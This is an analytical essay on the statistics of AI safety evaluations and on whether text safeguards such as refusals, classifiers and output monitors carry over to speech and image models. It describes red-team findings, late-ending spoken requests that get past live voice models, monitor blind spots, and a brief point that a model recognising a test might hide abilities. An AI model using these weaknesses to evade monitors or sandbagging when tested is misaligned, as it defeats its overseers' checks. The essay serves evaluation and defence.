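In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI sorts every test prompt by whether it led to a safe picture, an unsafe picture that the safeguards blocked, or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. It uses an exact McNemar test to compare the share of prompts in each category with that of Images 2.0. The last category matters most, and its overall share fell from 1.64% to 1.09% for Sunburst and to 1.41% for Flare, but neither change was significant.

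The card gives only percentages by category, but these fit just a few possible sample sizes. The table shows the smallest number of prompts that fits each category, with the number of unsafe pictures shown:

| Category | Prompts | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Extremism | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 265 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Abuse | 118 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
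| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 245 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

With counts this low, the test had little chance of detecting a difference. If fewer than six prompts change outcome, an exact two-sided McNemar test can't be significant at the 5% level even when they all change in the same direction, because five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. In the extremism category, a new model could have repeated the old failure and added five more, raising the rate from 2.6% to 15.4%, and the increase would not have been statistically significant.

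Wrongdoing is the only category in the card where both new models showed more unsafe pictures than Images 2.0. OpenAI correctly calls the minor regressions in its results not significant. But if Flare's eight failures were on different prompts from the old model's six, the upper limit for the increase is about three percentage points, on a base of 2.45%. The rate could have fallen slightly or more than doubled, and a reader can't tell which from the table.

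This table is still better than what most developers publish, because OpenAI used a paired comparison and warned that small samples limit precision in some categories. If the company added the number of prompts, b, c and a margin for each category, readers could judge for themselves whether the safeguards had held.

### When nothing goes wrong

Neither model in Images 2.5 showed an unsafe extremist picture, but that doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is

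(1 − p)^n

When none of n prompts produces a failure, the largest failure rate that the data can't reject at the 5% level is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For 39 prompts, it is 7.4%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 ÷ n. When there are some failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives an exact limit, which is about 12% for Images 2.0's one failure in 39. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the interval's use for harmful replies.

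Turning the calculation round gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a particular rate:

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A failure rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for swearing but not for a complete recipe for a pathogen, since a determined attacker can ask 1,000 times.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times less likely at the higher rate, so it is strong evidence for the lower one. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only about 1.3 times less likely at the higher rate. Adding more ordinary prompts is therefore a very slow way to learn about rare harms.

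Better attacks provide more evidence per test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. The numbers are invented, but the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two success rates. If a campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence of safety. For a voice model, a few skilled people trying accents, interruptions and long conversations could provide more evidence than thousands of synthetic recordings.

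### Items that are not independent

All these formulas assume that the results are independent, but in converted tests they often are not. A developer might record 50 harmful requests in 30 voices and count 1,500 items. If Larch refuses a request in one voice, it will probably refuse it in most of the others, so the recordings contain much less information than 1,500 different requests would.

With m results for each prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of items is

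n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the 1,500 recordings are worth about 97 independent items.

Images 2.0 has a milder version of this problem. Its thinking mode produced so few unsafe pictures on the first run of 3,112 prompts that OpenAI ran the prompts again until it had 6,944 pictures. Of these, 6.7% broke the rules. The 95% interval would be about 0.6 points either side if the pictures were independent, and about 0.9 points if repeats of a prompt always had the same outcome, since the effective sample would then be 3,112. The correction matters more for the 464 unsafe pictures, because a few prompts may have produced many of them, and OpenAI does not report how many different prompts produced them.

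Miller shows how to correct the standard error from the results, without guessing ρ. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one, so its 9,622 questions were worth about 1,000 independent ones. TroubleshootingBench needs the same correction because it has three questions for each protocol, which is why its smallest margin appears above as a range.

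Repeated attempts do help to estimate how many of the changes counted in d are noise, since a model's answer to the same question can vary. Kübler and colleagues point out that answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the system is processing. Running the text test twice shows how many outcomes change when the modality stays the same.

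Averaging several attempts at each question reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to 10 reduced the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More attempts can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B to a safety prompt matched the majority of 20 replies 92.5% of the time, and that using three replies raised this to 95%.

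The number of attempts must be the same in both modalities. OpenAI counts a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would solve 46% of such challenges. If the developer allowed only one attempt in speech because audio is expensive, the score would fall to 5% with no loss of ability.

### Many comparisons at once

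The Images 2.5 card compares two new models with the old one on three outcomes, in nine categories and overall, for a total of 60 tests. If nothing had changed, about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. OpenAI marks 12 as significant and states that it did not adjust for multiple comparisons. These 12 results are not independent, because a model that produces more safe pictures will usually have fewer to block.

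Leaving the tests unadjusted for multiple comparisons is the cautious choice when the aim is to find regressions. Adjusting would make each regression harder to flag, and a false alarm leads only to some extra checking.

Non-inferiority tests work differently. If the verdict requires all nine categories to pass, the developer doesn't need to adjust, because a model that is too unsafe in even one category still has at most a 5% chance of passing. The difficulty is that a safe model may fail. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all nine is

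0.8^9 ≈ 13%

To raise this to 80% with a two-point margin, the developer would need about 3,300 items in each category instead of 1,550. Pooling the categories into one average could hide a serious loss in a small category. A better compromise is to decide before testing to use tight margins for the most dangerous categories and wider ones for the rest.

If a developer tests 10 categories and sees no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on each category's failure rate, taken alone. But to be 95% confident that none of the 10 rates is above 0.1%, the developer needs about 5,300 trials without a failure in each category. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits for this kind of problem, where many rare events might occur and none has yet.

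### Grader error

Mistakes in grading usually make two models look more alike, which helps the developer pass. Suppose a grader catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A true fall of five points in safety then appears as

5 × (0.80 − 0.02) = 3.9 points

Because the grader misses some failures, a model tested on enough items could pass with a four-point margin even though the real fall was five points. The misses also mean that more trials are needed to rule out a low failure rate. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 5,000 trials with no detected failures, rather than 3,000.

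The grader's error is more dangerous when it differs between modalities. Suppose 5% of Larch's written replies and 7% of its spoken ones are unsafe. The grader catches 90% of the unsafe replies in text but only 60% in speech, where it works from imperfect transcripts. It will report 4.5% for text and 4.2% for speech, so speech will look slightly safer. A larger sample would not correct this error, and would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

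Capability scores can also depend heavily on the scoring rule. When Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in the text of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems, the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Spoken and drawn answers both need new rules of this kind. The developer should therefore have people check a random sample of results in each modality, including ones the grader marked as safe, and correct the scores before calculating any interval.

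### What more items can't fix

A model can pass a non-inferiority test because the test was too weak to detect a difference. The FDA calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference assay sensitivity. Two drugs can look equally good in a trial because both work or because neither does. Similarly, a model may refuse the same prompts in text and speech only because they are so blunt that almost any model would refuse them. In the second set of GPT-4o results, nearly every score in both modalities was 0.97 or higher, which leaves little room to see a difference. A developer can check for this problem by running the same prompts on a version without safety training, such as the one OpenAI gave its first GPT-Live red teamers. If that version also scores 99%, the prompts are too easy.

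Weak elicitation causes a similar problem in capability tests. Asking 10,000 questions at the lowest reasoning effort would give a very precise estimate that understates the model's capability. Subtracting an allowance from the margin, as Larch's developer did, works only if the developer has some idea of how much performance the test is missing.

The interval also applies only to the kinds of items tested. If a model answers three thousand short requests in a quiet room without a failure, that result doesn't put a bound on its failure rate in long conversations over a bad line, or for a threat that the prompts didn't cover.

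Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur argues that if it then follows a single policy, such as hiding an ability or refusing everything suspicious, the trials are no longer independent. All 3,000 clean results would come from that one policy and could be weak evidence of how the model behaves with real users. New modalities could make this worse, because the model may easily distinguish a synthetic voice reading a dangerous request with no background noise from a real customer. Recordings of real people in ordinary rooms would make the test harder to recognise, while another 3,000 prompts in the same synthetic voice would not.

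## Whether the parent's safeguards work in the new channel

When a parent model is over a risk threshold, its developer releases it on the strength of its safeguards. A voice or image feature built on that model can inherit the safeguard verdict only if the safeguards work on speech or pictures as well as they do on text. In biology, OpenAI protects its text models with four layers, which OpenAI describes in its card for GPT-5:

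1. Refusal. The model declines a dangerous request or answers it only in general terms.
2. Input check. A fast classifier scans the user's messages for biology and passes anything it finds to a slower reasoning model, the monitor.
3. Output check. The same pair examines the reply, and the monitor decides whether the user may see it.
4. Account review. Automated systems and human specialists look through conversations afterwards and ban users who are trying to create a biological threat.

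Each layer can lose something in a new modality:

| Layer | Text | Speech | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model has the whole request | The model may start answering before the request is complete | The request may look harmless until the model draws it |
| Input check | Exact words | Perhaps only a transcript, with errors and no sounds | Exact words, but also uploaded pictures to interpret |
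| Output check | Can finish before the user sees the reply | Has to act while the user is listening | Can finish first, but has to interpret a drawing |
| Account review | Exact record, plenty of time | Depends on what the developer stores | Needs a reviewer that understands pictures |

Checks on speech are harder mainly because there is less time to run them. Time matters less for image generation, because the user is already waiting for the picture. The main difficulty there is that a monitor has less information and has to work out what a drawing would help someone do.

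The output monitor matters most because the text verdict relies on it heavily. In one test of GPT-5, 19 biologists spent about 380 hours looking for ways past its safeguards and submitted 46 reports. OpenAI judged that three contained information practically useful for developing a bioweapon, and that the output monitor would have blocked all three. For GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Live delegated to at launch, OpenAI similarly reports that persistent experts could get past the model's own training but the monitor identified the serious cases. A safeguard verdict therefore needs more than evidence that refusals transfer well, as OpenAI found they did in GPT-4o.

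### Filters that read transcripts

For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing text moderation model on transcripts of what the user and the model said, and blocked the output in certain severe categories. Reusing the moderation model takes little extra work and keeps the benefit of its earlier development, but it can be no better than the transcript. OpenAI did not publish the moderation model's recall (the share of violating items it caught) on either transcripts or ordinary text.

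Poor audio can also weaken the model's refusals and the classifiers at the same time. The card's anecdotal evidence that noise, echo and interruptions reduced safety was about the system's general behaviour, and noise also makes transcripts less accurate. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request, but this helps less if both depend on the same poor recording.

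Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, measured part of the accuracy that a text filter loses to transcription. They trained one version of the filter on clean text and another on both clean text and text that had been converted to speech and back. The first classified 90.2% of spoken test clips correctly, and the second 93.6%. Training on imperfect transcripts removed about a third of the errors, so a developer that moves a text filter to speech unchanged is probably missing an easy improvement.

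Some harms don't show up in a transcript. Google's Gemini 3, acting as a safety judge on the same clips, was right about the content 93.4% of the time. When it also had to identify the voice, for example as a child's or a particular celebrity's, it got both right only 35.7% of the time. The voice is much of the harm in an impersonation. For a catastrophic-risk verdict, though, the content score is more relevant, because it hardly matters who is asking about a pathogen.

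Even that score is only indirect evidence. The benchmark's 15 harm categories include weapons and terrorism, but none is specifically for biology or cybersecurity. Kang and colleagues report accuracy, which mixes missed harms with false alarms. Of the unsafe clips, they kept only those that an ordinary transcript filter had failed to flag, so the scores don't represent typical requests.

Their results are more useful for deciding which conditions to test. Background noise lowered their own system's score for content and voice together from 83.2% to 79.3%. Language may matter more. A small version of their text filter, trained with labels only in English, had an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) of 0.86 in English and 0.56 in Hindi. A developer that has measured its safeguards on spoken English shouldn't assume the result holds in other languages.

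### What a user may hear before a check acts

GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause or interrupt. The safety checks that can steer a reply or end the call therefore have to work while the model is speaking. OpenAI designed these checks to be on par with its text safeguards, but does not report their recall or how quickly they act.

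A rough calculation shows what is at stake. The most a user hears of a dangerous statement before the check acts is

words heard = words per second × (seconds of speech the check needs + seconds it takes to decide)

People speak at about 2.5 words per second. The audio safety checks that Kang and colleagues timed took 0.8 to 3.2 seconds per clip, though some of those times include network delays. If a check examines speech in five-second pieces, the user could hear 15 to 21 words before it finishes. OpenAI's checks may be faster.

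A 20-word leak in speech can reveal a temperature or the name of a reagent, but not a whole protocol. In its text safeguards, OpenAI worries less about a single reply that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. By the same reasoning, a short spoken leak is tolerable as long as the user can't call back repeatedly for the rest. The developer should therefore measure how much leaks to each account over time, as well as in each call.

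The developer could also hold the audio back until the check has finished. A 1.4-second check would have made GPT-4o's average wait about five times as long. Few customers would accept this in every conversation, but the developer could limit the delay to cases where a fast classifier detects biology. Work that GPT-Live delegates to the flagship model is easier to protect, because the answer can go through a complete text check before the voice model reads any of it out.

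The check on the request has a timing problem of its own, since a live model may begin to answer before the user has said the part that makes the request harmful. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Intent Arrives Late*, tested this on four models that can listen and speak at once. They wrote 98 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair open with the same words, but one ends harmlessly and the other harmfully. Xiao and colleagues then varied how late the ending arrived:

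| Model | Began answering before a late ending | Helped with harmful requests: prompt ending → late ending | Helped with harmless requests: prompt ending → late ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 64% | 60% → 74% | 99% → 100% |
| Moshi | 36% | 32% → 43% | 61% → 59% |
| VoiceChat-11B | 42% | 3% → 12% | 77% → 81% |
| FLM-Audio | 96% | 46% → 18% | 72% → 38% |

Three of the models helped with more harmful requests when the ending came late. FLM-Audio helped with fewer, but the last column shows that it also helped with fewer harmless ones. Without the harmless half of each pair, a developer could have mistaken the drop in harmful help for an improvement in safety.

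The counts are small (VoiceChat-11B's rose from three requests to 12), and "helped" includes asking a question in order to continue. These results aren't evidence about GPT-Live, which has separate checks around the model. They do mean that a test made up of complete, fluently spoken requests can overstate a live model's safety, and that the developer should record whether each check acted before or after the answer began.

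The voice model is also unlikely to do the monitor's job. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, a 2026 paper on five model families, found that the models began to speak in response to questions and pauses but showed little consistent response to false claims or hazards. Two of them seldom warned of a danger even when given the chance to speak.

### Images 2.0, layer by layer

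OpenAI has published far more about its image safeguards. In its general safety test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI also checked whether each layer would have caught the pictures that broke the rules. The prompt layer examines the request and the image layer examines the finished picture:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
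| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe final output | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The safeguards missed a violating picture about three times as often in thinking mode, yet the final output was equally safe. The share of all pictures that are unsafe and get through is

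share that break the rules × share of those missed

Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%

Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%

Thinking mode made up for the layers' misses by producing fewer unsafe pictures, so OpenAI is right that neither mode was less safe on this test. But thinking mode's safety depends more on the model's own behaviour. If an update made it produce unsafe pictures as often as standard mode does, and the layers still missed 12.5% of them, about 2.8% of all pictures would be unsafe and get through. A developer that inherited the 99% figure without the two numbers behind it would not foresee this risk.

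Recall could be lower in thinking mode even if the filters work just as well there. Thinking mode's safety training probably removes the most blatant cases, leaving pictures that are harder for any filter to recognise. Thinking mode may also use reasoning or web search to add details that can't be predicted from the prompt. OpenAI could separate these explanations by comparing the layers only on prompts that produced a violating picture in both modes.

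The prompt layer is the closest thing here to a text filter that a developer might carry over. On its own, it would have let through 156 bad pictures in standard mode, or 5.0% of everything generated, and 242 in thinking mode, or 3.5%. Adding the image layer reduced both rates to under 1%. This is the clearest published evidence that checking the request is not enough when the output is a picture.

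The two layers' errors are also fairly independent. If they were fully independent, 2.9% of bad pictures would get past both layers in standard mode and 12.0% in thinking mode, close to the actual 3.9% and 12.5%. Recall fell in thinking mode mainly because each layer caught fewer bad pictures, not because their misses overlapped more.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports only final outcomes, not each layer's recall. A reader can estimate the combined recall by dividing the blocked share by the sum of the blocked and shown shares. In the sexual category, this estimate is about 98% or higher for Images 2.0 and both new models. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, it is 80% for Images 2.0, 78% for Sunburst and 74% for Flare. The wrongdoing figures come from only about 30 cases each, and they may be too high if OpenAI counted blocked prompts that would have led to a safe picture. Even so, a developer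 can't assume that a good average applies to the category it worries about most.

### The 772-image biology test

None of those results is specific to biology. OpenAI also tested how well its monitor enforces the image-specific biology policy, using 772 images in this risk category. OpenAI found that the monitor's recall and precision (the share of flagged items that violate the policy) were "comparable" to those of similar text systems.

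The card gives no figures for either system. The GPT-5 card, from eight months earlier, has some for text:

| Text check | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier: is this about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor: is it dangerous? (hard cases) | 83.8% | 64.7% |

An image monitor comparable to the first row would miss one dangerous picture in 25, and one comparable to the second would miss about one in six. OpenAI presumably meant something like the second, since the image monitor also judges danger, but OpenAI's text systems may have changed since then.

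Recall depends on the difficulty of the test as well as the quality of the monitor. OpenAI built the text monitor's test from borderline cases and from successful attacks that an earlier version had missed. If the 772 images were more ordinary, the same recall on them would suggest a weaker monitor.

Precision is harder still to compare. If all 772 images had violated the policy, every flag would have been correct and precision would have been 100%, so either the set included harmless images or OpenAI measured precision on something else. Precision also depends on the share of images that are dangerous. A monitor that catches 84% of dangerous images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has a precision of 99% when half the images are dangerous, but 8% when one in 1,000 is.

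To support the word "comparable", OpenAI would need to publish the number of dangerous and harmless images, the recall and false-alarm rate of both systems on cases of similar difficulty, and the largest difference between the systems it was willing to accept. The set of 772 images is large enough. If half of them were dangerous, a recall of 84% would have a 95% confidence interval of less than four percentage points either side. The Images 2.5 card repeats the word "comparable" and does not even give the number of images.

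Public benchmarks can't yet settle the question. *SafeVision* (2025) introduced two new collections of unsafe images because the usual test sets for image filters were becoming saturated and covered too few kinds of harm. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests how well image filters adapt to different policies, an ability OpenAI's monitor needed to take on the new biology policy.

### Reviewing accounts afterwards

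Account review can make up for some of what the live checks miss. If a check catches half of a user's dangerous requests and its misses are independent, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of five, and one catch may be enough to stop the user. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that a blocked reply triggers an automated review, with human review when needed, and that misuse can lead to suspension. For Images 2.0, OpenAI added the image monitor's findings to the signals it uses to spot misuse over time.

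In a new modality, though, the misses may not be independent. If the transcription system gets the same technical name wrong every time, a text filter could miss all five requests. Reviewers who read only the transcripts would miss them too. They have more time than a live check, so they could listen to the recording, but only if the developer has kept it. GPT-Live uses the same review and enforcement systems as OpenAI's text models, but its card does not specify whether reviewers work from sound or text.

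### Testing the complete system

The developer should test the safeguards with the same harmful content in each modality. It can write a set of dangerous requests, have people speak them, and adapt them into requests for pictures. It should run every safeguard layer on every item, even if another layer has already caught it, as OpenAI did for the two image layers. A model that refuses well produces few dangerous outputs to test the output monitor on, so the developer also needs dangerous outputs from a version that rarely refuses.

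Measuring the layers separately matters because small losses multiply. Suppose Larch, the invented model, is over the High threshold in biology and its developer gets these results:

| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Larch gives a harmful answer | 10% | 15% |
| The checks miss a harmful answer | 5% | 20% |
| The user receives a harmful answer | 0.5% | 3% |

Users receive six times as many harmful answers from Larch in speech as in text, even though it refuses only slightly less often and the checks still catch four harmful answers in five. The developer should count a spoken answer as caught only if the check acted before the user heard the dangerous part.

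The developer then has to test the complete product in the configuration it will release. This can go wrong even in text. The UK's AI Security Institute found an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't confirm that the final set-up worked. OpenAI reports that the final set-up blocked all the verified serious attacks from its other outside testers. A voice feature that relies on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards inherits that uncertainty.

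The same test should measure false alarms, because a filter that blocks every request will catch all the dangerous ones. The harmless requests should closely resemble the dangerous ones. Kang and colleagues, for instance, matched 4,275 unsafe English items with 4,275 harmless ones that contain suspicious words or sounds. False alarms can also be more disruptive in speech, where a check may end the whole call. The voice classifier in GPT-4o unnecessarily cut off some conversations in languages other than English.

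A filter that raises few false alarms can still miss many harmful items. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of text filters, found that dedicated safety filters raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. If the parent's text filter were that weak, matching it in speech would not show that the new channel is safe, so the developer needs a minimum recall as well as a comparison with text.

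The developer may also have to reset the score at which a filter blocks something. For Kang and colleagues' system, a middle setting gave the best accuracy, at 86.6%, while the lowest and highest settings they tried gave 35.8% and 40.4%. Accuracy counts a missed harm and a false alarm equally, but for biological weapons a missed harm is worse, so a developer would want a lower setting. The developer would need to choose it using speech or pictures rather than copy it from the text filter.
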